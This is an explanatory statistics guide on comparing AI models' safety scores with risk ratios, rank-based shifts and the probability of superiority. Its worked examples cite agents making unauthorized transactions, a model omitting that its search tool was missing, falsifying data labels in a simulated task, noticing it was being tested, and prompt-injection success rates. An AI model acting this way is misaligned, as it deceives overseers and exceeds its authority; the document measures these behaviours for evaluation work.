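A ratio alone doesn't show how common the harm is. With the confirmation policy on, Astra disrupted a service in 0.3% of tasks and Sol in 1.0%, while Astra made unauthorized transactions in 4.3% and Sol in 7.4%. Sol's rate was 3.3 times Astra's for disruptions and 1.7 times for unauthorized transactions, so the ratio shows a larger improvement on disruptions. But switching from Sol to Astra would prevent more unauthorized transactions, about one in every 32 tasks, compared with one disruption in about 140 (author's calculations).

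Developers still publish ratios without the underlying rates. OpenAI's product announcement *GPT‑6 Astra* says that Astra produced unintended outcomes "89% less often" than Sol on an internal test of computer use, but doesn't give either model's rate. That could mean a fall from 50% to 5.5% or from 0.1% to 0.011%. The rates in the system card's workplace table correspond to reductions of 82% without the policy and 62.5% with it (author's calculation), and the announcement doesn't explain how its test relates to the one in that table.

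Ratios can also change a lot when the better model's rate is low. In another test, OpenAI took away a model's search tool and counted how often the model failed to mention this in its answer. The main text of the system card reports that Sol's failure rate was 10 times Astra's. A later appendix, written after OpenAI slightly updated the test, gives rates of 77.8% for Sol and 1.6% for Astra, a ratio of about 49. If Sol's rate was also near 78% in the first version, then Astra's was about 8%, and the difference grew only from 70 to 76 percentage points (author's calculation).

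A difference alone can make real progress look negligible. OpenAI also tested attacks that place malicious instructions in material an agent reads, such as a web page. With Astra, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. This is a gain of less than four percentage points, but the share that succeeded fell by a factor of 18, from 3.77% to 0.21% (author's calculation). That reduction matters when an attacker can try thousands of times. Dividing the rates of successful defense instead gives a ratio of only 1.04. Because the risk ratio depends on whether one counts the model's failures or its successes, a safety report should always divide failure rates.

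The simplest solution is to report both failure rates, along with their difference and their ratio. *ObjexMT* (2025), which tests how well models identify the hidden goal of a jailbreak conversation, comes close to this in its table of effect sizes. For the largest gap it lists, it reports a difference of 12.2 percentage points in accuracy, a ratio of 1.25, and one extra correct answer for every 8.2 conversations. Readers can check these numbers against each other.

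### How unequal samples affect the precision

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, gave Astra and Sol a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models. According to OpenAI, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and Sol in 36 of 100 (36%). Sol's rate was about 212 times Astra's (the risk ratio) and 35.8 percentage points higher (the risk difference; both are the author's calculations).

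Astra had a hundred times as many runs, so one might expect most of the uncertainty to come from Sol. For the ratio, the opposite is true. As Higgins and colleagues note, statisticians usually analyze ratios on a logarithmic scale. With *x*₁ failures in *n*₁ runs for one model and *x*₂ in *n*₂ for the other, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is approximately

√(1/*x*₁ − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*x*₂ − 1/*n*₂)

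For rare failures, the counts of failures matter much more in this formula than the counts of runs. Astra's 17 failures contribute about three times as much to the sum under the root as Sol's 36. The standard error of the risk difference works differently:

√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂)

Here nearly all the uncertainty comes from Sol, which had a high failure rate and only 100 runs. The next table keeps both failure rates fixed and changes the number of runs (author's calculations, treating the runs as independent).

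| Runs | 95% interval for the risk ratio | 95% interval for the risk difference |
|---|---|---|
| Sol 100, Astra 10,000 (actual) | 123 to 364 | 26.4 to 45.2 points |
| Sol 10,000, Astra 10,000 | 132 to 341 | 34.9 to 36.8 points |
| Sol 100, Astra 100,000 | 157 to 286 | 26.4 to 45.2 points |

Extra runs of Sol would make the difference much more precise but barely improve the ratio, while extra runs of Astra would do the reverse. It therefore made sense for Apollo to run Astra more often than Sol if the aim was to estimate a ratio. With only 100 runs of Astra, it would most likely have seen no falsified labels. These data don't support a figure as exact as "about 200 times less often", so "at least 100 times less often in this task" is a safer summary.

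All of these runs repeated a single simulated task, so the intervals don't show how the ratio would vary across other tasks. Apollo also found that Astra often mentioned being tested, in 41% of samples at one of its higher reasoning settings. Apollo doesn't regard Astra's low rates of misbehavior as substantial evidence about its alignment, both for that reason and because Apollo had only three days for testing.

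## The Hodges-Lehmann shift: how far one distribution sits from the other

Zolfaghari's 24 failed calls could reverse the comparison of two models because an average gives every extreme score its full weight. In *Estimates of Location Based on Rank Tests*, Hodges and Lehmann (1963) looked for a measure that a few bad data points can't move so easily. Tests that use only the order of the scores already had this advantage, but they gave a p-value, not the size of the difference, so Hodges and Lehmann derived an estimate from them. For two models, this estimate, now called the Hodges-Lehmann shift, is the median of the differences between every score from one model and every score from the other.

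### A worked example

Suppose a newer model, A, gets harm scores of 0, 20 and 25 on a scale from 0 to 100, and an older model, B, gets 15, 30 and 60. Subtracting each of A's scores from each of B's gives nine differences.

| | A scored 0 | A scored 20 | A scored 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B scored 15 | 15 | −5 | −10 |
| B scored 30 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| B scored 60 | 60 | 40 | 35 |

In order, they are −10, −5, 5, 10, 15, 30, 35, 40 and 60. The middle one is 15, so by this measure A is 15 points safer. SAS's *The NPAR1WAY Procedure*, a manual page for a statistics program, writes the general formula as

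shift = median of (*Y*ⱼ − *X*ᵢ) over all *i* and *j*

where the *X*ᵢ are here A's scores and the *Y*ⱼ are B's. If the number of differences is even, the shift is the average of the middle two.

The models' average scores, 15 and 35, differ by 20, and their medians, 20 and 30, differ by 10. The difference in averages is the average of the table's nine entries, and the 60 in the corner pulls it up. The difference in medians is the center entry, B's median minus A's, and the other entries don't affect it. The shift is the median of all nine entries, so every score has some influence on it, but an entry far above the median counts no more than one just above it.

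### Getting a confidence interval by counting

The interval for the shift comes from the Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test, the usual rank test for two separate groups of scores. The test counts the pairs in which B's score is higher than A's, which are the positive entries in the table (seven out of nine here). If both models had the same score distribution, all 20 possible orderings of three A scores and three B scores would be equally likely. All nine differences are positive in only one of these orderings, and none are positive in only one other.

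To turn this test into a confidence interval, the evaluator subtracts a proposed shift from all of B's scores and runs the test again. If the proposed shift is right, the adjusted scores are distributed like A's, and the test should usually find no difference. The interval consists of all the shifts that the test doesn't reject. The evaluator doesn't have to repeat the test for each shift, because the number of positive differences after the subtraction equals the number of original differences above the proposed shift. The evaluator can instead sort the original differences and count in from each end to find the interval's limits (author's calculations).

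| Differences dropped at each end | Interval | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −10 to 60 | 90% |
| 1 | −5 to 40 | 80% |
| 2 | 5 to 35 | 60% |

The whole range of differences misses the true shift only if all nine lie on the same side of it, which happens in 2 of the 20 orders. The range therefore has 90% coverage, so three scores per model are too few for a 95% interval. Four per model are enough, since the whole range then has 97% coverage. Evaluators should check the coverage of the interval their software reports. According to R Documentation's *Wilcoxon Rank Sum and Signed Rank Tests*, the manual page for the test in another statistics program, R gives a warning when it can't reach the requested coverage and substitutes an interval with lower coverage.

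With larger samples, a formula replaces the list of orders. For *n*₁ and *n*₂ scores without ties, the lower end of the 95% interval is the difference whose position in the ordered list is

*n*₁*n*₂/2 − 1.96 × √(*n*₁*n*₂(*n*₁ + *n*₂ + 1)/12)

rounded down, and the upper end is equally far from the top. With 100 scores per model there are 10,000 differences, and the interval runs from the 4,197th to the 5,804th (author's calculation).

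This approximation can be poor in small samples. In an example from SAS's manual, the estimated shift is 0.35, and the 98% interval is 0.00 to 0.82 by the approximation but 0.00 to 1.33 by the exact method. Exact intervals contain the true shift at least as often as their stated confidence level, and often more, because the available confidence levels come in steps. Both methods assume independent scores, so treating repeated attempts at one scenario as independent makes either interval too narrow.

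### When both models answer the same prompts

The nine differences include comparisons between scores on different prompts, so they mix the gap between the models with differences in prompt difficulty. If both models answered the same prompts, the evaluator can subtract A's score from B's on each prompt. Suppose the scores above came from three shared prompts, in the order listed. B then scored 15, 10 and 35 points higher than A.

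The matched version of the shift takes every pair of these differences, including each difference paired with itself, and averages the two. Here that gives 10, 12.5, 15, 22.5, 25 and 35. Their median is 18.75, which is the matched shift (author's calculation). In symbols, it is

median of (*d*ᵢ + *d*ⱼ)/2 over all *i* ≤ *j*

where *d*ᵢ is the difference on prompt *i*. The quantity it estimates is called the pseudomedian, and it equals the ordinary median if the differences are spread symmetrically.

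The interval for the matched estimate comes from the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which ranks the differences by size and adds up the ranks of the positive ones. If the models were equally safe, each difference would be as likely to be negative as positive. Three prompts give eight possible patterns of signs. The full range of averages, from 10 to 35, misses the true value in the two patterns where all the signs are the same, so its coverage is 75%. The unmatched interval with 80% coverage ran from −5 to 40, almost twice as wide. A 95% interval requires at least six prompts (author's calculations).

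### If one distribution is not a shifted copy of the other

The shift is easiest to interpret if B's score distribution has the same shape as A's but sits 15 points higher. Then every quantile is 15 points higher, the differences in averages and in medians estimate the same number as the shift, and that number fully describes how the two distributions differ.

If the shapes differ, the shift is the median difference between a random score from one model and a random score from the other. R Documentation calls it "a common misconception" that the shift is the difference in medians. The two measure different things, so they can disagree without either being wrong. A user on R's mailing list had two samples with medians of 613.5 and 189, about 424 apart, but the program gave a shift of 291.5, with an interval from 58 to 639 (answered by Winsemius, 2011, in *medians in Wilcoxon disagree with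 median function*).

Harm scores rarely fit the shifted-copy assumption, because the scale has a floor of 1. If a model scores 1 in 60% of its sessions, a copy of its score distribution shifted up by one point would contain no 1s. But a model that gets less safe usually still scores 1 in most sessions, and only some of its other sessions get worse.

The rank test concerns the chance that a random score from one group is lower than a random score from the other, with ties counting as half. Many evaluators also believe that it compares medians, but *The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney Procedure Fails as a Test of Medians* (Divine et al., 2018) shows with real and constructed data that it doesn't. The paper recommends reporting the probability instead of medians.

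A hypothetical safety example shows the problem. Two models have 100 sessions each, and every session scores either 1 or 5. The older model scores 5 in 40 sessions and the newer one in 10. Both medians are 1, yet the rank test gives a p-value of about one in a million (author's calculation). The test correctly detects a difference, since the newer model fails a quarter as often. But an evaluator who described the result as a difference in medians would be wrong, because the medians are equal.

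The problem also affects scores with more than two values. *t-tests, non-parametric tests, and large studies* explains that a difference in spread can produce a small p-value even when the averages and medians are equal. Harm scores are usually skewed, and *Analyzing lognormal data*, a guide to one common kind of skewed data, explains that two lognormal distributions with different medians have different shapes. The assumption needed to read the result as a difference in medians therefore rarely holds for lognormal data.

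The shift is in points, so it assumes an evenly spaced scale, just as an average does. People sometimes misunderstand this because the shift comes from a rank test, which needs only the order of the scores to check whether two distributions are the same.

### Robustness and efficiency

If B's score of 60 were recorded as 6,000, perhaps because of a typing error, the difference in averages would jump from 20 to 2,000, but the shift would still be 15. A single bad score can change an average by any amount. Changing the shift by any amount would require corrupting half of one model's scores, or about 29% of the scores from each model.

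Zolfaghari's failed calls show how this protection can help. They made up 8% of the larger model's scores, and giving them the worst possible score raised that model's average harm by 0.84 points. The shift would have moved only from the 50th percentile of the valid differences to about the 54th (author's calculation). Leaving the failed calls out would still be better than relying on the shift to limit their effect.

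This protection sacrifices little precision when the data are clean. Hodges and Lehmann proved that, in large samples, the shift is as efficient relative to the difference in averages as the rank test is relative to the t-test, the standard test for averages. For normally distributed scores, that efficiency is 3/π, or about 95%, so the shift needs about 1,047 scores to be as precise as the difference in averages is with 1,000. For any other continuous shape, the efficiency is at least 86%, and it can be well above 100% if extreme scores are common. These figures assume that one distribution is a shifted copy of the other, so they don't directly apply to scores piled up at the bottom of a scale.

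In safety work, an extreme score may also be the most important result. If the 6,000 were a real measurement of harm, reporting only the shift of 15 would hide it. Robust methods limit the influence of extreme scores whether they reflect errors or real harm, and only someone who reads the transcripts can tell which.

### Why the shift is so often zero

The Hodges-Lehmann shift is the median of all pairwise differences between two models' scores, so it is zero whenever more than half of those differences are zero. This happens if each model gets the lowest score in at least 71% of its sessions, because at least 0.71 × 0.71, or about 50.4%, of the pairs are then ties (author's calculation). The shift is zero even if, in the remaining sessions, one model always scores 2 and the other always scores 10.

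Even when fewer than half of the pairs are ties, the shift is zero if neither model is favored in half or more of the pairs. The matched version has the same weakness when the models tie on most prompts.

The interval can be as misleading as the shift itself. In the example with scores of 1 and 5, the newer model does better in 36% of pairs, worse in 6%, and ties in 58%. Counting in from each end of the ordered list gives an interval from 0 to 0. A report could therefore state a shift of 0.0 with a 95% interval from 0.0 to 0.0 beside a p-value of one in a million. Anyone who saw only the shift and its interval would think a precise study had found no difference.

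Pass-or-fail scores make the problem worse because the shift can then take very few values. It is 1 if the older model fails and the newer one passes in more than half of all pairs, and 0 if neither model outperforms the other in more than half. In Apollo's simulated research task, GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 0.17%. Sol failed and Astra passed in about 36% of pairs, which is less than half, so the shift is 0. In OpenAI's later test with the missing search tool, Sol failed 77.8% of the time and Astra 1.6%, so the shift is 1 (author's calculations). The failure rates describe both results far better than the shift does.

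Heavy ties can also make the result of a rank test depend on the software. *Assumptions and testing* (2015) discusses a comparison of 11 statistics packages that didn't always agree on the same rank test, mainly because they handled ties differently. In the example data, from rats balancing on a rotating cylinder, 19 of the 24 values were identical. The researchers who compared the packages had ruled out a t-test for such data, but the post argues that a rank test "isn't very attractive, either."

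Dropping the sessions with the lowest score before calculating the shift can make an improved model look worse. If a model gets rid of its mild failures, only its severe ones are left in the comparison.

### Differences at each quantile

When no single shift turns one distribution into the other, the evaluator can let the shift vary along the scale. Doksum (1974), in *Empirical Probability Plots and Statistical Inference for Nonlinear Models*, defined the shift function as

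Δ(*x*) = *G*⁻¹(*F*(*x*)) − *x*

Here *F*(*x*) is the share of the newer model's scores at or below *x*, and *G*⁻¹ gives the score at which the older model reaches that share. The result is the difference between the two models at one quantile.

Here are two invented models with 100 sessions each:

| Harm score | Older model: sessions | Newer model: sessions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 81 |
| 2 | 13 | 10 |
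| 3 | 10 | 3 |
| 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 2 | 0 |
| 9 | 0 | 6 |

The newer model scores 2 or less in 91% of its sessions. The older model reaches 91% at a score of 3, so Δ(2) is 3 − 2 = 1. Repeating this at chosen quantiles gives the following differences, where a positive number means the newer model is safer (author's calculations).

| Quantile | Older model | Newer model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
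| 50% | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 70% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 80% | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| 95% | 4 | 9 | −5 |
| 99% | 6 | 9 | −3 |

About 57% of pairs tie, so the Hodges-Lehmann shift is zero. The averages are also close, at 1.61 and 1.64. The newer model has fewer mild failures but much worse severe ones, and both differences are visible in the quantiles but not in the shift or the averages.

A difference at the 95% quantile is the gap between the two models' scores at that position in their own rankings. Different prompts may be at that position for each model, so a five-point difference doesn't mean that the score on any particular prompt got five points worse.

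Doksum also gave confidence bands for this function. *Plotting with confidence*, by Doksum and Sievers, compares several kinds. Each covers the entire function at once. If the whole band lies above zero, the newer model is safer at every quantile. If no horizontal line fits inside the band, the shifted-copy assumption is wrong, so a single shift can't describe the difference.

The simplest band is least informative about the worst scores, where safety evaluators need it most. With 100 scores per model, the 95% band has no upper limit other than the end of the scale for roughly the worst 19% of scores. Getting an upper limit at the 95% quantile takes about 1,500 scores per model, and even with 4,100, the worst 3% still have none (author's calculations). Doksum and Sievers preferred a second band, which is somewhat wider in the middle but much narrower toward the ends.

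Researchers in neuroscience and psychology use later versions of the method. *An updated guide to robust statistical methods in neuroscience*, by Wilcox and Rousselet (2023), covers recent work on effect sizes and includes R code. A typical analysis, described in *Age-related delay in information accrual for faces*, compares two groups at the nine deciles (the 10%, 20%, ..., 90% quantiles). It estimates each decile with a weighted average of the sorted scores. It computes confidence intervals with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples the observed scores, and adjusts them so that all nine have a joint coverage of about 95%.

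Nine deciles are not enough for harm scores. In the example above, the newer model is at least as safe as the older one at every decile, and the problem appears only above the 90% quantile. Before seeing the results, an evaluator should choose higher quantiles to add, going as far up as the number of sessions allows. With 100 sessions, the 99% quantile depends on the one or two worst, so it may be steadier to use a tail average, which is the mean over a chosen share of the worst outcomes.

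A hierarchical version of the method can handle data in which each model attempted each scenario many times. *The relationship between self, value-based reward, and emotion prioritisation effects* applied it to experiments in which each participant completed many trials. The researchers calculated the quantiles for each participant under each condition, subtracted them, and tested the differences across participants. For AI models, scenarios would take the place of participants, so that a hundred attempts at one scenario would not count as a hundred independent scenarios.

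### Few AI evaluations use the shift

The Hodges-Lehmann shift is common in statistics software but rare in AI evaluation, including published safety comparisons. One reason is that few benchmark papers contain any statistics. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, cites a finding that only 16% of more than 400 papers did.

Recent tools for evaluators mostly report effect sizes other than the Hodges-Lehmann shift. Arawjo's package, evalstats, includes both Wilcoxon tests but reports a rank correlation as the effect size for the signed-rank test, although an appendix to the paper connects that test to the Hodges-Lehmann method. *SafeLLM4SE* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI systems that write software, combines the Mann-Whitney test with Cliff's delta and an interval for the difference in averages. Cliff's delta is the share of pairs favoring one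 model minus the share favoring the other. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a library that reports a difference in score with an interval and a p-value.

*Creating a digital poet* (Tohar, Hayat and Leshem, 2026) is an AI-related study that does use the shift. It asked 50 humanities students and graduates to judge whether poems were by a person or an AI model, with three poems of each kind per participant. For each participant, the researchers took the share of human poems labeled "human" and subtracted the share of AI poems labeled "human". These differences averaged 0.020. The matched shift was 0.00, with an exact 95% interval from −0.1667 to 0.1667.

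The limits of that interval are one sixth on either side of zero. With three poems of each kind, every participant's difference is a multiple of one third, so the average of any two differences is a multiple of one sixth, and the interval can only end at one of those multiples. With severity levels from 0 to 4, the matched interval is just as restricted and can only end at whole or half points.

Safety researchers more often combine a rank test with averages. *Safe for Whom?* (2025), for instance, compares safety scores that judges gave with and without information about the user. It reports average scores with 95% intervals but takes its p-values from the signed-rank test. A rank test and a difference in averages measure different things, and they can sometimes favor different models. If the invented models in the quantile example had 200 sessions each in the same proportions, the rank test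 would favor the newer model with a p-value of about 0.007, but the older model would still have the lower average harm score (author's calculation). Reporting those averages beside that p-value would make the older model appear significantly safer.

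## The probability that one model's response is safer than the other's

The probability of superiority is the chance that a random response from one model is safer than a random response from the other, with ties counting as half. It runs from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 neither model tends to be safer. It is the natural effect size to report with a rank test, because both depend only on which of two scores is higher. Unlike an average or the Hodges-Lehmann shift, it doesn't require an evenly spaced scale.

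### Counting pairs

Suppose model A gets harm scores of 0, 4 and 2 on three prompts and model B gets 5, 3 and 1. Comparing each of A's scores with each of B's gives nine pairs.

| | A scored 0 | A scored 4 | A scored 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| B scored 5 | A safer | A safer | A safer |
| B scored 3 | A safer | B safer | A safer |
| B scored 1 | A safer | B safer | B safer |

A is safer in six of the nine pairs, so its probability of superiority is 6/9, or about 0.67. In symbols, it is

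θ = P(*A* < *B*) + ½ P(*A* = *B*)

where *A* and *B* are random harm scores from the two models. The Mann-Whitney *U* statistic, which the rank test uses, is the number of pairs that A wins, here 6. Dividing it by the number of pairs gives θ. Newcombe (2006), in *Confidence intervals for an effect size measure based on the Mann-Whitney statistic*, advocates θ as a general measure of how far apart two distributions are.

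θ equals the area under the ROC curve, known in machine learning as the AUC. The curve shows how well someone could guess which model produced a response from its harm score alone, if they guessed B whenever the score was above some threshold. For every threshold, it plots the share of B's scores above it (correct guesses) against the share of A's scores above it (wrong guesses). If the area is 1, some threshold separates the two models' scores perfectly.

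Two models can behave differently and still have a θ of 0.5. In *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, Grendár (2025) simulated two bell-shaped distributions with the same center, one 30 times as wide as the other, and θ averaged 0.50 over 10,000 repetitions. θ is also 0.5 when one model always scores 5 and another scores 1 half the time and 9 the other half, but only the second ever does serious harm.

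### Cliff's delta, odds and the win ratio

Several other measures can be calculated from the same counts of wins, losses and ties. In the earlier example, the two models score only 1 or 5, with a 5 in 40% of the older model's sessions and 10% of the newer one's. The newer model wins 36% of pairs, loses 6% and ties 58%, which gives these results (author's calculations).

| Measure | Formula | Result |
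|---|---|---|
| Probability of superiority (θ) | wins + half of ties | 0.65 |
| Cliff's delta | wins − losses, or 2θ − 1 | 0.30 |
| Odds | θ ÷ (1 − θ) | 1.86 |
| Win ratio | wins ÷ losses | 6 |

Medical researchers use all of these. *Rethinking the Win Ratio* (Even and Josse, 2025) describes the win ratio and the "net benefit", which has the same formula as Cliff's delta. The odds are calculated by counting half of the ties for each model, whereas the win ratio excludes ties. A reader told only that the newer model "wins six times as often as it loses" wouldn't know that most pairs were ties.

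With pass-or-fail scores, Cliff's delta is the difference in failure rates (40% − 10% = 0.30), and the win ratio is the odds ratio. The win ratio here is 6, but the newer model fails a quarter as often as the older one, not a sixth.

### Why "small, medium, large" doesn't suit safety scores

McGraw and Wong introduced the measure to psychologists in 1992 as the "common language effect size", hoping that people without statistical training would understand it. They calculated it from averages and standard deviations, assuming bell-shaped distributions. Cliff (1993) argued for counting wins and losses directly, which doesn't require that assumption. Vargha and Delaney (2000) extended McGraw and Wong's measure to any ordered scores, counting each tie as half a win. Their *A* measure is the θ used here. *On Causal Inferences for Personalized Medicine* (Greenland, Fay and colleagues, 2020) lists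 other names for it, including the Mann-Whitney parameter, the probabilistic index, the relative treatment effect and the concordance index.

The measure came with labels, which people derived from Cohen's *d*. For two bell curves of equal width, θ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *d*/√2, so the conventional values of *d* translate as follows (author's calculations, except for the last column).

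| Cohen's *d* | Equivalent θ | Equivalent Cliff's delta | Usual cut-off for Cliff's delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (small) | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.147 |
| 0.5 (medium) | 0.64 | 0.28 | 0.33 |
| 0.8 (large) | 0.71 | 0.43 | 0.474 |

The second column lists Vargha and Delaney's cut-offs. The usual cut-offs for Cliff's delta, which *SafeLLM4SE* repeats, don't match them because they are values of a different quantity, the share of the two curves' combined area that doesn't overlap. A θ of 0.565 is therefore a small effect by Vargha and Delaney's cut-offs, but the equivalent Cliff's delta of 0.13 is below the usual cut-off for "small". *SafeLLM4SE* does call its cut-offs general guidelines and says that the importance of an effect depends on the task.

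A worse problem for safety scores is that Cliff's delta can't exceed the share of the older model's responses that are at all harmful, because the newer model can't win a pair when the older model's response is harmless. If the older model fails on 14% of prompts and the newer one never fails, the harm has been eliminated, but Cliff's delta is 0.14, too low to count as even a small effect. GPT-6 Astra's 18-fold reduction in successful attacks through hidden instructions, from 3.77% to 0.21%, gives a Cliff's delta of only 0.036 and a θ of 0.52 (author's calculations). Safety reports should omit the labels and publish the shares of wins, ties and losses.

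### Confidence intervals near the ends of the scale and with many ties

The Brunner-Munzel method is the most common way to get an interval for θ when the two distributions may have different shapes. It adds and subtracts a multiple of the standard error, so the interval can extend below 0 or above 1, which is impossible for a probability. Schüürhuis, Konietschke and Brunner (2025), in *A New Approach to the Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Compatible Confidence Intervals*, give an example with ten values in one group and seven in the other, where the estimate is 0.80 and the 95% interval runs from 0.55 to 1.05. In their simulations with 15 to 30 values per group and equal spreads, the interval's actual coverage fell below 92.5% when θ was above about 0.8.

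In their own interval, the standard error shrinks as θ approaches 0 or 1, so the interval can't extend below 0 or above 1. Its coverage stayed above 92.5% for θ up to about 0.85 with equal group sizes and 0.9 with unequal ones.

Another solution is to calculate the interval for the logarithm of the odds and convert it back. *Transcutaneous Electrical Nerve Stimulation Integrated into Pants*, a trial of pain relief after hip surgery, gives the formula:

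ln(θ ÷ (1 − θ)) ± 1.96 × SE ÷ (θ(1 − θ))

where SE is the standard error of θ. In the simulations of *Group sequential methods for the Mann-Whitney parameter*, the test based on these log odds never exceeded its stated error rate, though it was sometimes too cautious. The Brunner-Munzel test tended to reject too often in small samples.

Fay and Malinovsky (2018), in *Confidence intervals of the Mann-Whitney parameter*, developed intervals that agree with the ordinary rank test. According to R Documentation's *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney test with Confidence Interval on Mann-Whitney Parameter*, their large-sample version extends one of Newcombe's methods with an adjustment for ties. It assumes proportional odds, meaning the odds of exceeding a harm level differ between the models by the same factor at every level. This assumption fails if a newer model has fewer mild failures but more severe ones.

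The next table applies all five methods to the models that score 1 or 5 and to the small example from Schüürhuis and colleagues. They calculated the Brunner-Munzel interval and the newer interval in the last column. This report's author calculated the rest, without the optional continuity correction.

| Method | θ = 0.65, 100 scores per model, 58% of pairs tied | θ = 0.80, 10 and 7 scores, no ties |
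|---|---|---|
| Brunner-Munzel | 0.59 to 0.71 | 0.55 to 1.05 |
| Log odds | 0.59 to 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.94 |
| Schüürhuis and colleagues | 0.59 to 0.70 | 0.53 to 0.93 |
| Newcombe, no adjustment for ties | 0.57 to 0.72 | 0.51 to 0.93 |
| Fay and Malinovsky | 0.59 to 0.70 | 0.51 to 0.93 |

With 100 scores per model and θ well away from 1, the choice of interval method makes little difference as long as the method handles ties. Newcombe's unadjusted interval is about a third wider than the others. In the small example, the choice can change the conclusion, because the log-odds interval includes 0.5 while the Brunner-Munzel test gives a p-value of 0.024 for the same data. An evaluator should therefore choose the method before seeing the scores and report the corresponding test.

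If every score from one model is safer than every score from the other, θ is 1 and the estimated standard error is zero, so the Brunner-Munzel interval is undefined. For this case, Schüürhuis and colleagues propose a 95% interval from *m*/(*m* + 3.84) to 1, where *m* is the number of scores in the smaller group. If *m* is 30, the interval starts at 0.89.

The newer method also rejected the null hypothesis slightly too often on small samples from a very skewed five-point scale, because nearly all the values fell into a few categories. Harm scores can cause the same problem when most of them are at the bottom of the scale. If only a handful of sessions score above the minimum, reporting the failure counts and an interval for the failure rates is better than relying on any of these methods. For fewer than 15 scores per model, Schüürhuis and colleagues recommend repeatedly shuffling the scores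 between the models, which works with as few as ten. All of these intervals assume that the scores are independent.

### Hand's paradox: safer in most pairs, less safe on most prompts

Model A was safer than model B in six of nine pairs. Here are the same scores by prompt.

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| Model B | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Safer model | A | B | B |

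B is safer on two of the three prompts. Both results are correct. They differ because only the pair count compares responses to different prompts, such as A's answer to prompt 1 with B's answer to prompt 3. Statisticians call this disagreement Hand's paradox, after David Hand, who described it in 1992.

Greenland and colleagues explain it with a result that Fay and colleagues proved in 2018. If all six scores are ranked together, from 0 for first place to 5 for sixth, switching from B to A moves the response to prompt 1 up five places, from sixth to first, and moves the other two responses down one place each. The average improvement is (5 − 1 − 1)/3 = 1 place out of six, and θ exceeds 0.5 by the same fraction, one sixth (author's calculation). The probability of superiority is thus an average of changes in rank, so one large improvement can outweigh two small losses.

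Rearranging A's scores among the prompts changes the prompt count without affecting the pair count (author's calculations).

| A's scores on prompts 1, 2 and 3 | B's scores | Pairs in which A is safer | Prompts on which A is safer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 4, 2 | 5, 3, 1 | 6 of 9 | 1 of 3 |
| 2, 0, 4 | 5, 3, 1 | 6 of 9 | 2 of 3 |
| 4, 2, 0 | 5, 3, 1 | 6 of 9 | 3 of 3 |

So someone who knows only the two score distributions can't work out how often switching models would help. For bell-shaped distributions with equal spread, Fay and colleagues showed that the two counts can point in opposite directions whenever θ is between 0.17 and 0.83. That range includes many comparisons that would be labeled "large".

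Even statisticians misread this measure. Greenland and colleagues wrote their paper to correct a 2016 article by Demidenko in a statistics journal, which became one of the journal's most downloaded within two years. The article said that a version of the measure was "the proportion of patients who get worse after the treatment." In its example, people who took a diet drug ended up one pound lighter on average than people who took a placebo, and the measure was 0.486. But if the drug took exactly one pound off everyone, nobody got worse. A lay reader who sees "safer 67% of the time" in a safety report will probably make the same mistake and take it to mean 67% of prompts.

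In medicine, the misreading is hard to check. *Sensitivity analysis for the probability of benefit in randomized controlled trials* notes that researchers never observe the same patient both with and without the treatment at once. They can sometimes give one patient each treatment in turn, but only if the effects wear off and the illness doesn't change in the meantime. AI evaluators can run both models on every prompt, with no effects carried over between runs. They have little reason to report only the unmatched probability, since the per-prompt count shows how often the other model would respond more safely to the same requests, which is what most readers want to know.

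When the two models can't get identical prompts, for example because a simulated user adapts to their answers, the evaluator can still compare sessions that began from the same scenario. Even and Josse recommend a similar approach for patients, pairing each one with the most similar patient in the other group. They show that this can reverse the recommendation obtained by comparing every patient in one group with every patient in the other. In data from a trial of over 12,000 patients with head injuries, the usual pairings showed no significant difference, but pairing similar patients significantly favored the placebo.

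### Reporting wins by prompt when responses vary

Counting each tie as half a win works well for the unmatched measure, but it hides how the models compared on each prompt. Greenland and colleagues point out that a treatment with no effect on anyone would then seem to harm half of the patients. Most prompts in a safety test end in a tie, so an evaluator should separately report the shares of prompts on which the newer model was safer, less safe, and tied.

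Models can also answer the same prompt differently each time. With several runs per prompt, the evaluator can compare every run of one model with every run of the other on that prompt, count each tie as half a win, and average the results across prompts. Here is an example with two runs per model (author's calculations).

| | A's two scores | B's two scores | A's wins, ties and losses | A's result |
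|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 0, 2 | 5, 5 | 4, 0, 0 | 1.00 |
| Prompt 2 | 4, 2 | 3, 3 | 2, 0, 2 | 0.50 |
| Prompt 3 | 2, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 2, 2 | 0.25 |

The average, 0.58, estimates the chance that A's response is safer than B's on a randomly chosen prompt, counting ties as half. It compares only responses to the same prompt. Its confidence interval should come from resampling whole prompts, because repeated runs of the same prompt give similar results.

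With one run per model, the same average is still a fair estimate, but the result for an individual prompt may be due entirely to chance. Suppose both models fail every prompt in 30% of runs. In a single run on 1,000 prompts, each model will look safer than the other on about 210 prompts, even though they are equally safe on every prompt (author's calculation). An evaluator with only one run per model should therefore report that a model gave the safer response on these prompts, not that it is the safer model on them.

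An evaluator needs many runs per prompt to find the share of prompts on which A is usually safer. That share can favor one model while the average probability of giving the safer response favors the other. If A gives the safer response 55% of the time on four fifths of the prompts and 10% of the time on the rest, it is usually safer on 80% of prompts, but its average is only 0.46 (author's calculation). Someone choosing a model for all of these prompts would care more about the average. The share is useful to a developer who wants to know where the model got worse.

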